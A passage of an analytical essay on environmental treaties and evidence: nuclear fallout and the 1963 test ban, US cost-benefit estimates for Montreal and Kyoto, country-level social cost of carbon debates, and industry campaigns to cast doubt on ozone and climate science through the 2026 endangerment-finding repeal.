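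Large explosions also pushed fallout high into the atmosphere, and it came down across the northern hemisphere. Scientists worried particularly about strontium-90, which takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. The body treats it like calcium, so cows that eat contaminated grass pass it on in their milk, and children who drink it build the strontium into their bones and teeth. Its radiation can cause bone cancer and leukaemia.

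In December 1958, scientists and other residents of St. Louis began collecting children's baby teeth to measure how much strontium the children had absorbed. A baby tooth takes in strontium around the time of birth and keeps it, so a tooth that falls out at age six or seven reflects the strontium in what the mother and baby ate years earlier. Parents sent each tooth with a card giving the child's date of birth, where the mother lived during pregnancy and how she fed the baby. A single tooth contained too little strontium-90 to measure, so the researchers sorted the teeth by year of birth and analysed them in batches. They had collected about 320,000 teeth by 1970.

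Louise Reiss, the doctor who directed the survey, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. Strontium-90 had risen steadily in children born in the early 1950s. Later batches of teeth showed that children born around 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 as those born around 1950.

The survey measured children's exposure to fallout and did not show that it had made any of them sick. It was also slow, because the teeth children were losing in 1961 had formed before most of the largest tests. The fiftyfold increase became known only after the treaty. Officials had more current information from testing milk. But the teeth made it hard for American parents to think of fallout as a problem only for Pacific islanders.

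President John F. Kennedy cited the danger to children's health when he defended the test ban treaty on television on 26 July 1963. He said the number of children with bone cancer or leukaemia might seem statistically small, but "this is not a natural health hazard—and it is not a statistical issue." He also argued that the treaty would reduce tension with the Soviet Union, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and restrain the arms race.

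Judging by the chronology, the evidence from teeth played a smaller role than the speech might suggest. President Dwight Eisenhower had offered the Soviet Union a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, more than two years before Reiss published. Kennedy repeated the offer in 1961 and 1962. The Soviet Union refused each time, and in September 1961 it broke a pause in testing that had lasted almost three years. Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962, knowing that they would put more strontium in American milk. Evidence of harm to American children had made him want both countries to stop testing, but it did not persuade him to stop without the Soviet Union.

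By the summer of 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had accepted the kind of treaty he had been refusing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and the Soviet Union was also quarrelling with China. These events explain the treaty's date better than the evidence about strontium in fallout, which had hardly changed in the meantime.

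The difficulty of detecting underground tests explains much of what the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned and allowed. Instruments could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit at least seven suspicious sites in the Soviet Union each year, but Khrushchev would allow no more than three. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, which were much easier to detect from a distance, as well as tests in space and under water, and it required no inspections. The United States then carried out about twice as many tests as it had before the treaty, all of them underground.

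Fallout may still have helped the treaty pass. Moving the tests underground gave people who were afraid for their children most of what they wanted, while allowing the weapons laboratories to go on developing bombs. If the public had been objecting mainly to the arms race, a treaty that let it continue would have been much less satisfying.

### American ledgers for Montreal and Kyoto

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compares what the United States could expect to gain and lose from the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate. The figures are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

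| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| US keeps to the Montreal limits alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| US keeps to the Kyoto limits alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The ozone figures came from the EPA, which counted health benefits as far ahead as 2165. If the United States had acted alone, it would have got 38 percent of the benefits, worth 65 times the cost. The White House economists' analysis of 1987 supported the same conclusion. But acting alone would mostly have delayed the ozone loss, because other countries' emissions would have grown. The EPA expected the world to lose 15.7 percent of its ozone by 2050 without controls and 10.4 percent if only the United States cut back. By 2100, it expected losses of 50 and 49 percent respectively.

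The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. They put the cost to the United States at between $91 billion, if countries could trade emission permits worldwide, and $852 billion, if they could not trade at all. Even the lowest cost was more than seven times the expected benefit. By these estimates, the United States would lose by joining, whatever other countries did. It would have been better off if no country complied than if all did, so Kyoto did not offer it an escape from a prisoner's dilemma.

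Nordhaus and Boyer published these estimates in 2000, three years after the Senate's 95–0 vote against a treaty like Kyoto, so senators were not relying on them. Sunstein argues only that senators had a rough sense that the costs were high and the benefits low. The estimates available at the time varied enormously, so a senator who already disliked the treaty could choose a high one. An early analysis by the Clinton administration put the increase in a family's yearly energy bill at $70 to $110, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household.

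Magraw (2008), then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, objected that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. He also thought Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities contribute to warming than to ozone loss. Both are reasonable criticisms of using the figures to judge what the United States should have done, but they are weaker objections to the claim that officials thought in roughly these terms.

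Sunstein himself raises a harder problem, which is that self-interest and equal concern for everyone on Earth would have led the American government to the same choices on Montreal and Kyoto. On these estimates, Montreal was good for both the United States and the world, and Kyoto was bad for both. To separate the two explanations, he relies on what officials discussed, which was mostly American deaths, jobs and energy prices. That is decent evidence, but a treaty that helped the world and hurt the United States would have been a better test.

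Self-interest also helps explain why other governments liked Kyoto more. Germany promised to cut its emissions to 8 percent below their 1990 level, but in 1997 they were already 10 percent below it because East German industry had collapsed. Britain was more than halfway to its target. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had fallen by 30 percent, so it had many surplus permits to sell.

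### The cost of one more tonne

The total harm a country avoids under a treaty includes both the harm avoided by its own cuts and the harm avoided by other countries' cuts. Economists can separate the two using the country-level social cost of carbon, which is the future harm, in today's money, that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to a particular country. The global social cost of carbon is the sum for all countries.

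Suppose it costs $40 to avoid emitting a tonne. A country that would suffer $48 of harm from that tonne gains by avoiding it, even if no other country acts, as in version (b) of the worked example. A country that would suffer $24 of harm is better off emitting it, as in version (c), however much harm the tonne does elsewhere.

In 2018, Katharine Ricke of the University of California, San Diego, and colleagues estimated the economic damage that an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does to almost every country. Their central estimate for the whole world was $417 per tonne, with a two-in-three chance that the true value lay between $177 and $805.

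| Country | Harm per tonne (US$) | Two-in-three range (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 86 | 49 to 157 |
| United States | 48 | 1 to 118 |
| Saudi Arabia | 47 | 27 to 86 |
| Brazil | 24 | 14 to 41 |
| China | 24 | 4 to 50 |

The ranking of countries changed less with the assumptions than the estimated amounts did. India ranked near the top under most assumptions, but estimates for the United States ranged from almost nothing to well above the cost of many emissions cuts. In the main version of the analysis, Russia, Canada and northern Europe gained from warming. When the researchers allowed for effects of temperature that build up over several years, every country lost, and Russia, Canada, Germany and France were among the biggest losers.

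If every country taxed carbon emissions only for the harm they do within its own borders, the taxes would cover only about 5 percent of the harm that emissions do worldwide. Nearly all the rest falls on people in other countries. But India, the United States and China are the three largest emitters, so evidence of harm at home could in principle persuade the countries whose emissions cuts matter most.

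More recent estimates make the case for acting alone look far stronger. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) found that 1°C of permanent warming lowers world output by more than 20 percent in the long run. Most earlier studies had found 1 to 3 percent. Those studies compared each country's hot years with its cooler ones after subtracting whatever happened to all countries in the same year, which also removed any damage a warm planet does everywhere at once. Bilal and Känzig instead looked at what happened to the world economy after the whole planet was unusually warm, for example because of El Niño. They found that global temperature predicts droughts, storms and heatwaves much better than a country's own temperature does.

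In a companion paper, *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) estimated that one tonne of carbon dioxide does $226 of harm to the United States and $216 to the European Union. The older method gave $22 and $28. They compared these amounts with the cost of replacing fossil fuels by 2050. About 23 percent of the American economy could switch at no net cost even if warming did no harm. The older damage figure raises the share worth switching to 30 percent, and the new one to 86 percent. The result for Europe is almost the same, though they had to assume that switching costs the same there as in the United States.

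If these estimates are right, the United States and Europe have been losing money for years by waiting for other countries to act. The same would not be true of small economies, which suffer only a small part of the harm from their own emissions. Even for the United States, about five-sixths of the harm from each tonne it emits would fall on other countries.

### How far to trust the numbers

The economist Richard Tol thinks estimates like these are badly wrong. Ricke's team relied mainly on an earlier model in which a country's temperature affects how fast its economy grows. Tol (2025), in *Climate Determinism Reborn*, points out that according to this model, 1°C of warming cut Nigeria's growth in income per person from 2.6 to 1.3 percent a year and raised Britain's from 1.6 to 2.0 percent. Before the Industrial Revolution, when the world was cooler, Nigeria should therefore have grown quickly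 and Britain slowly. Studies that relate growth to the change in temperature rather than its level find effects about a hundred times smaller.

His different objection to Bilal and Känzig is that they measured the damage from unexpected departures from the temperature trend, then applied it to decades of warming that people can see coming. They acknowledge that they have to assume expected and unexpected warming do similar damage, and that their method captures adaptation only imperfectly. They also have data from only one planet, and their main dataset covers 60 years. In that dataset, a temporary 1°C shock reduced output by 14 percent after six years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 22 percent.

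Tol's own estimates also depend on debatable assumptions. Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, put the global social cost of carbon at $7 per tonne of carbon, or about $2 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Their estimate is this low mainly because they assume countries become less vulnerable as they grow richer. Published estimates of the global cost differ by a factor of several hundred.

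Curtin and Burgess (2026) argue in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* that better methods cannot fix this problem, because the effect of climate on an economy varies too much between places and periods, and a few economic disasters and miracles can dominate the results. They do not deny that emissions do harm. Pielke reports in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics* that Curtin and Burgess re-ran three prominent studies, including Bilal and Känzig's, and found that a small number of outliers drove the results. But Bilal and Känzig, using much the same data, had checked for this and reported that no particularly influential years explained their results.

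One prominent estimate of the economic damage from climate change has been retracted. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported in *Nature* that climate change would make the world 19 percent poorer by mid-century than it would otherwise be. Other researchers then found that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, had raised the projected loss for 2100 from about 23 to 62 percent. Another critic showed that the authors had treated neighbouring regions as independent evidence and so understated their uncertainty. *Nature* required them to retract the paper instead of correcting it, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, and they did so in December 2025. By then the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had used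 the paper's results in its climate scenarios.

The retraction showed the risk of basing a policy on one number, but it did not show that climate damage is small. The corrected estimate for mid-century was 17 percent, with a wider margin of error. The risk is greater when a policy's estimated benefits are closer to its costs. The American case for the ozone treaty would have survived even if the EPA had overestimated the benefits fiftyfold. Policies to cut emissions, however, cost about $80 per tonne on average, which is between the old estimate of the harm to the United States, $22, and the new one, $226. An error in the method is therefore enough to change whether the estimated benefit to the United States exceeds the cost.

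Governments can also choose which harm to count. During Donald Trump's first term, the EPA started counting only damage inside the United States and gave less weight to future damage. Agarwala and Tol report that these changes cut the official figure from $43 to between $3 and $5 per tonne. In his second term, the White House told agencies to ignore the measure unless a law required it, though the evidence on climate damage had not weakened in either term.

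### Countries that expect to gain, and islands that expect to drown

A government that expects warming to help its own country has no selfish reason to prevent it. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.9 percent of its income and Africa 3.9 percent, but the United States only 0.45 percent and China 0.22 percent. Russia would gain 0.65 percent, mostly from better harvests. At a climate conference in Moscow in 2003, Vladimir Putin joked that warming would let Russians spend less on fur coats.

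Russia nevertheless ratified the Kyoto Protocol the next year, which brought it into force. The European Union had just agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and the treaty gave Russia permits to sell. Russia expected to gain from warming but joined a treaty against it because of these other benefits. Offering such benefits is easier than convincing the country that warming will hurt it. Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the Congressional Budget Office, made the related point that global carbon taxes and permit trading lower the total cost of cutting emissions but hardly change which countries benefit from the cuts.

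The forecasts also disagree about which countries would gain or lose most. Nordhaus and Boyer forecast that western Europe would lose 2.8 percent of its income, far more than the United States, which would make European enthusiasm for climate treaties look like self-interest. In Ricke's main estimates, northern Europe gains and the United States is among the biggest losers. A UC San Diego press release about that study, *New Research Forecasts U.S. Among Top Nations to Suffer Economic Damage*, noted that Europe had led on climate although the United States and India faced much more harm. European governments cannot have acted on both forecasts, and may have acted on neither. Bilal and Känzig's method may not resolve this disagreement because it loses information about differences between places, as the EDHEC Climate Institute points out.

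Low-lying island states have much more at stake and much less power. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people, and most of its land is less than three metres above sea level. Its emissions are so small that cutting them to zero would not protect it. The economists' measure counts national costs in dollars, which grow with a country's population and income, so Tuvalu's disappearance would count as a smaller loss than the damage from one bad storm in Florida.

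The islands have used what influence they have in negotiations and courts. They helped get the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement, but they had nothing to offer or threaten that would make large emitters meet it. Australia's response to Tuvalu is typical. A treaty that took effect in August 2024 lets up to 280 Tuvaluans a year move to Australia, and Australia also promised money for coastal protection. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before making a security pact with any other country. Australia remains one of the world's largest coal exporters.

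### Why harm abroad usually leads to aid

Governments care at least a little about foreigners. In version (c) of the worked example, each country gains 1 by continuing an activity that makes its neighbour lose 7. A government that cared about its neighbour's losses one-seventh as much as its own would be ready to stop. One that cared a tenth as much would continue, because stopping means giving up the whole gain, but it would still be willing to spend something on aid, which can be as small as it likes. The payments to Japanese fishermen and the visas for Tuvaluans are what we would expect from such mild concern.

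A government may change an activity that harms people abroad when those people can put pressure on it and the change requires little sacrifice. France never signed the 1963 treaty and tested bombs in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, thousands of kilometres from Paris. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and unions and consumers boycotted French goods and services. In 1975 France moved its tests underground, which ended the fallout from its atmospheric tests but let it keep its nuclear weapons, as the United States had done.

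Evidence of harm at home is most persuasive to a government when the country's own restraint would prevent enough of the harm to justify the cost, as it did for the United States and CFCs. It probably also helps if voters can picture the victims. Sunstein thinks fear of skin cancer was one reason Americans gave up aerosol sprays so readily, and a forecast of national income in 2100 is unlikely to have the same effect. India is near the top of most lists of countries that warming will hurt, and on Ricke's central estimate it would benefit from any emissions cut that cost less than $86 per tonne, yet it is still building coal power stations. Its government may doubt such estimates, or care more about affordable electricity now than about harvests later in the century.

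## Organized campaigns to cast doubt on ozone and climate science

Manufacturers of CFCs, and later companies that sold oil, coal and cars, paid for campaigns to convince Americans that the science was less certain than it was. The campaigns may have delayed regulation and probably affected what many Americans believed about climate change. There is much less evidence that they determined the outcome of a treaty.

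Organized doubt is a funded effort to make settled findings look uncertain. Ordinary scientific dissenters also dispute accepted findings, but they publish their objections where other researchers can test them. People who honestly object to a policy's cost may accept the science completely, as Senator Robert Byrd did when he opposed a treaty like Kyoto. These three kinds of opposition are hard to separate in practice, because a lobby group can quote a sincere dissenter, and a politician who dislikes a policy's cost may find it easier to attack the science. An objection that was fair in 1979 may also be misleading by 1999.

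### The ozone campaign

The chemical industry began to fight Molina and Rowland's hypothesis soon after they published it in 1974. Its trade associations started a publicity campaign and put more than $5 million into research, according to Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012). The aerosol industry paid a British professor to tour the United States attacking the theory, but reporters discredited him. The industry then blamed volcanoes for the chlorine in the upper atmosphere, according to LitCharts' study guide to *Merchants of Doubt*. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* implied that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency.

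Some of the industry's objections were fair at the time. In 1979 DuPont stated, "No ozone depletion has ever been detected," according to *Du Pont*, Greenpeace's critical history of the company. This was true, but waiting to detect depletion would have committed the world to decades more ozone loss.

DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy in 1980, when the EPA was considering limits on CFC production. The EPA dropped the idea after Ronald Reagan took office, and DuPont suspended its search for substitutes. The lobbying may have contributed to the EPA's decision, but Reagan opposed regulation anyway, and the science was becoming less alarming. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate had fallen to 2 to 4 percent. In 1986 the Alliance was still calling the science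 too uncertain to justify action, according to SourceWatch's *Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy*, though it accepted the idea of a global limit that September.

Some sceptics doubted the science without being paid to do so. *Dynamics of Doubt*, a study of American refrigeration engineers between 1974 and 1989, links the engineers' resistance to their professional identity.

The challenge inside Reagan's cabinet in 1987 also seems to have come more from concerns about cost and ideology than from industry money. That February Paul Gigot, a *Wall Street Journal* editorial writer on a White House fellowship, asked in a memo whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified phasing down CFCs. He complained that the administration would have to "penalize our own industry" or find itself allied with Germany's Green Party. The National Security Archive sees the memo as part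 of an effort to reopen the debate over the science late in the negotiations. Gigot's question was reasonable, since nobody had yet proved what caused the ozone hole, but he was plainly worried about cost too. The effort failed that June, when Reagan chose the stricter controls.

Attacks on ozone science resumed once the treaty was secure. According to Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's book *Merchants of Doubt*, the physicist Fred Singer argued in the *Washington Times* in 1991 that the science was still too uncertain and that the Ozone Trends Panel was wrong. In September 1995, three months before the American deadline for ending CFC production, some Republicans in Congress wanted to delay or repeal the phase-out. At a House science hearing, one of them said there was "no established consensus" about the problem, but he could not produce any peer-reviewed evidence when challenged. Three weeks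 later Molina, Rowland and Crutzen won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the deadline stayed in place.

### The attack on the IPCC's chapter 8

The Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied at the Madrid meeting, had existed since 1989. Its income from dues rose from $1 million in 1994 and 1995 to $3 million in 1996 and 1997, according to the Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition Denial and Delay* (2019). The coalition's *The Challenge to Policymakers*, a sheet from the early 1990s, cited satellite data that seemed to show the world cooling. The apparent cooling was a real scientific puzzle at the time, but researchers later found that they had not properly allowed for changes in the satellites' orbits, and the corrected data show warming.

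In a nine-page paper circulated in the spring of 1996, the coalition accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing", a phrase that echoed the "ethnic cleansing" of the war in Bosnia. The coalition compared the October 1995 draft of chapter 8, on human influence, with the published version, and complained that the authors had deleted passages expressing doubt. Ben Santer, the chapter's lead author, had revised it after the Madrid meeting.

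The physicist Frederick Seitz took the accusation to a much larger audience in the *Wall Street Journal* on 12 June. He wrote that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process", and suggested that governments might have to abandon the IPCC's work on climate science. Seitz was a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, so readers had reason to take him seriously. He also chaired the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank that sent Congress sceptical pamphlets that had not been peer-reviewed. He had not attended the IPCC meetings and did not contact Santer before publishing.

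Santer and 40 colleagues replied in the same newspaper on 25 June that the IPCC's procedures required them to respond to comments from reviewers and governments. Santer had removed a concluding summary because no other chapter had one, and had kept the summary at the front. He finished the changes before the full IPCC accepted the report in Rome that December. The IPCC's leaders pointed out that the American government had called it "essential" in its review for the authors to revise the text after Madrid.

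The critics had found a gap in the rules. Edwards and Schneider (1997) concluded in *The 1995 IPCC Report* that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after governments had accepted it. Schneider had sided with Santer by signing his letter, which makes this concession more convincing. But none of the 96 countries represented in Madrid supported the accusation. *Nature* called the coalition's charges generally false, though it said the revisions might have subtly favoured the report's conclusions.

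Donald Rheem, a spokesman for the coalition, told *Physics Today* that the group did not oppose the IPCC report's conclusions. He said it objected only that the revisions made human influence look more certain than it was. If so, the complaint was about the tone of one chapter, which hardly justified a charge of cleansing.

The United States still accepted binding targets five weeks after Seitz's article, but Santer had to spend most of that summer defending himself instead of doing research. Other scientists could reasonably have concluded that working on a politically important chapter was risky.

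### What the industry knew

In December 1995, a month after the Madrid meeting, the coalition's technical advisers circulated a draft guide to climate science by Lenny Bernstein of Mobil. Bernstein wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions was "well established" and "cannot be denied", according to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*. He also examined the main arguments of scientists who rejected the consensus and found them unconvincing. Climate Investigations Center's *The Voice of Industry* reports that the coalition cited some of those scientists in its newsletter that month and stated that there was "no credible scientific evidence" that people had caused climate change. The coalition dropped Bernstein's section on the sceptics before it distributed the guide. The draft became public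 years later through lawsuits over car emissions.

The draft does not prove that the coalition privately accepted everything it denied in public. Saying that emissions could affect the climate is a weaker claim than saying they already had, and Bernstein also listed real uncertainties. The newsletter is more damaging because the coalition used it to promote arguments that its own adviser had just rejected.

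Exxon left more detailed evidence. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers from the company and its predecessor. They found 16 projections of global warming made between 1977 and 2003 and compared them with the warming that followed. They counted a projection as accurate if it matched observed warming within the margin of error.

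Ten of the 16 projections (63 percent) passed this test. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 (83 percent) passed. After they adjusted for the actual increase in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, 75 percent passed by either count. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade.

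Supran and his colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error from assuming no warming. If the world warms by 0.18°C per decade, a forecast of 0.20°C misses by 0.02°C and a forecast of no change misses by 0.18°C, so the skill score is 1 − 0.02 ÷ 0.18, or 89 percent. The company's projections averaged 67 percent. NASA scientist James Hansen's well-known 1988 projections scored between 38 and 66 percent.

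These projections turned out to be good, but Exxon's managers could not have known that in 1982. The company had also published some of them in scientific journals, and its scientists knew about as much as academic researchers did, so it was not hiding a unique discovery. (Two of the study's three authors have advised people suing oil companies.) The company's later public statements are harder to defend. Its scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. He still called the evidence "not compelling" in 2005, four years after the IPCC judged that greenhouse gases had probably caused most recent warming.

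### How doubt changes the ranking of outcomes

In version (b) of the worked example, each country gains 4 from an activity but does 5 of harm to itself, so it stops regardless of what the other does. Suppose a campaign persuades one government that the harm is only 70 percent likely to be real. The government now expects 3.5 of harm from its own activity, so it expects to come out 0.5 ahead by continuing. Confidence below 80 percent brings back the prisoner's dilemma. A treaty could still help, because the government also expects to avoid harm from its neighbour. But if its confidence falls below 40 percent, it expects less than 4 of harm from both countries combined and would rather have no limits at all.

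The more the benefits of acting exceed the costs, the more doubt it takes to make acting seem not worth the cost. The table uses the previous section's estimates of American benefits and costs, and the assumption that acting brings no benefit if the science is wrong.

| American decision | Benefit if the science is right | Cost | Confidence needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the Montreal limits alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | 1.5% |
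| Join the Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | Not worthwhile even at 100% |
| Avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide (older estimate of harm) | $22 | $80 | Not worthwhile even at 100% |
| Avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide (2025 estimate of harm) | $226 | $80 | 35% |

On these figures, doubt about the science could hardly have changed the American decision on CFCs, and opponents didn't need it to defeat Kyoto. Doubt helps opponents most when the benefits are only a few times the costs, as in the newest climate estimates. But politicians don't weigh costs and benefits this exactly. Many respond to what voters believe, and doubt gives them a respectable reason to wait.

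### What doubt achieved

The campaigns benefited from journalists' habit of quoting both sides. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. They reported in 2004 that 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that it was natural. Some of that balance was appropriate early in the period, since the IPCC could not detect human influence in 1990, but by 2002 it was badly out of date. A later study by Maxwell Boykoff found that American newspapers had largely stopped giving the two views equal attention by 2005 and 2006.

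In an experiment published in 2017, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97 percent of climate scientists agreed that people were causing warming, and participants' estimates of that agreement rose by about 20 percentage points. Almost all of the gain disappeared when the researchers also showed them a petition claiming that more than 31,000 scientists disagreed. Seitz had helped launch the petition in 1998 with a covering letter. The experiment is good evidence that a message casting doubt can cancel an accurate one, at least for a few minutes, but it did not test whether such messages change votes.

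Evidence from real campaigns is mixed. Before the Kyoto conference in 1997, industry groups spent about $13 million on advertisements against the treaty, while the Clinton administration argued for action. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after this debate and found that overall opinion had barely changed, but Democrats and Republicans had moved further apart. The advertisements mostly attacked the treaty's cost and its exemption for developing countries, so the study offers little evidence about the effect of casting doubt on the science.

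Public opinion did shift later. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose from 35 percent in 2008 to 48 percent in 2010, although the science had not weakened. But the country was also in a deep recession, and critics had recently publicized hacked emails between climate scientists.

The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap argued in 2003 that doubt about climate science had helped defeat Kyoto in Congress. After Republicans won control in 1994, they invited a larger number of sceptical scientists to testify, which made the field look evenly divided. There is also evidence that industry influenced President Bush's decision to reject Kyoto. A briefing note for an American official who met the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, in June 2001 included the line that Bush had rejected it "in part, based on input from you". But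 officials often flatter their guests, and the note does not show whether the input concerned science or cost.

The Senate's 95–0 vote in 1997 is strong evidence for the opposing view, that cost and the exemption of developing countries would have defeated Kyoto anyway, because senators voted the same way whether or not they accepted the IPCC's finding. Without the campaign, weaker measures at home or a different treaty might have had more support, but it is hard to believe that Kyoto would have won the 67 votes it needed.

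### Why the climate campaign lasted longer

CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell the chemicals that replaced them. Once it expected strict limits, it had more to gain from a market for substitutes than from disputing the ozone science. Oil and coal companies, by contrast, got most of their business from fossil fuels, and other firms were likely to make the solar panels and batteries that would replace them. A few years' delay in regulation was worth far more to them than the campaign cost.

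Companies that saw other opportunities left the Global Climate Coalition. BP and DuPont left in 1997, Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999. The coalition closed in 2002, after Bush had rejected Kyoto, and said it had served its purpose.

Money was not the only motive for these campaigns. Singer kept attacking ozone science after the producers had accepted the treaty, and he also joined the attack on Santer. Oreskes and Conway argue that he, Seitz and a few other physicists saw environmental regulation as a threat to the free market, which would explain why they continued whether or not an industry needed them. Ozone denial had little effect without the producers, but climate denial kept wealthy backers and became part of a political party's identity.

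### The Energy Department's report and the endangerment finding

In 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding was the legal basis for American limits on vehicle emissions. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed to repeal it, partly on the grounds that the science was too uncertain. The EPA relied on a new report by five scientists known for doubting the seriousness of climate change, all chosen by Energy Secretary Chris Wright. The White House had recently dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the official national climate assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

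The five took four months to write their report. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that scientists had exaggerated the danger. They had held these views for years and had published some of them in scientific journals, so they were sincere dissenters. But the project looked more like organized doubt because the government chose only critics, let them work in secret and then used their conclusions to support a policy it already wanted.

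More than 85 climate experts answered the Department of Energy (DOE) report within the 30-day comment period. Their review of over 400 pages, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (2025), edited by Dessler and Kopp, gives many examples of selective evidence in the report. The working group's five members had written, without any statistical analysis, that there was no obvious acceleration in sea level rise. The rate had more than doubled, from about 0.08 inches a year in 1992 to 0.18 in 2024. The group had also used the American Corn Belt, which covers less than 1 percent of the planet, as evidence that models predict too much warming. The reviewers accepted some of the group's points, such as the lack of any trend in how many hurricanes reach the American coast, but replied that hurricanes were becoming more intense and bringing more rain.

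Steven Koonin, one of the five, told The Japan Times (2025) that this looked like "exactly the kind of discussion" he had hoped to start. Judith Curry, another of the five, was less pleased with the general reaction and complained in *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025) of "whining and posturing" by scientists and their professional societies.

In *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), the National Academies also reviewed the research published since 2009 and concluded that the evidence of current and future harm to Americans was "beyond scientific dispute".

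Two campaign groups sued the Energy Department over its climate advisory group, under a law that requires federal advisory committees to meet openly and include a fair balance of views. The government eventually stopped contesting the violation, and on 30 January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the department had broken the law. Records he ordered the department to release showed at least 18 secret meetings (Smith, 2026, *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*). The judge ruled on how the advisory group had worked and did not decide whether its science was right.

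Two weeks later the EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway. It wrote in a footnote that it was not relying on the report "for any aspect of this final action", according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*. Andrew Dessler, who had organized the scientists' review, thought the EPA had dropped the report because it could not defend it in court. The agency argued instead that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, and that vehicle emissions are too small for limiting them to matter. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) point out in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the second argument is still partly scientific.

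The new arguments may also be more useful to opponents of regulation. A later administration could reverse a finding that the science is uncertain. But the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes that if the courts agree that the law does not cover greenhouse gases at all, no future administration could use it to limit them. The futility argument also does not depend on doubt about warming, because a government can accept that emissions are dangerous and still say that cutting its own would achieve little, as in version (c) of the worked example.

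Twenty-four states, along with cities and environmental and health groups, have challenged the repeal in a federal appeals court in Washington. In July 2026 many of them asked the court to pause the case because the EPA had replaced the report with a new analysis of futility that the public had not had a chance to examine. Francis Menton, a lawyer who supports the repeal, called the challengers' reasons trivial in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) and accused them of stalling. By mid-August the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments. The EPA was also moving to weaken the limits on power plants, according to Earthjustice's *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026).

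## Why some evidence moved treaties and other evidence did not

Governments restricted CFCs twice before anyone had proved that CFCs were destroying ozone, first in American spray cans and then through the Montreal Protocol. They have never restricted carbon dioxide as tightly. Yet NOAA climate scientist Sean Davis writes in *Ozone hole is both environmental success story and global threat* (The Conversation, 2018) that scientists in 1987 were less sure of the risks of CFCs than they are now of the risks of greenhouse gases. So greater scientific certainty can't explain why the ozone treaty went further.

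The table compares the main findings by certainty and four other criteria. Its last column shows what governments did next, whether or not the finding was the reason.

| Finding | Vivid? | Cause certain? | Who was harmed | Talks under way? | Affordable remedy? | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory that CFCs destroy ozone, 1974 | No | No | Everyone, in future | No | Yes, for spray cans | US banned most CFC aerosols (1978) |
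| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | No | Hardly anyone yet | Yes | Mostly | Agreed to halve CFCs (1987) |
| Proof against CFCs, 1987–88 | Partly | Yes, over Antarctica | Northern countries, slightly | Yes | Increasingly | Agreed to end CFCs (1990, 1992) |
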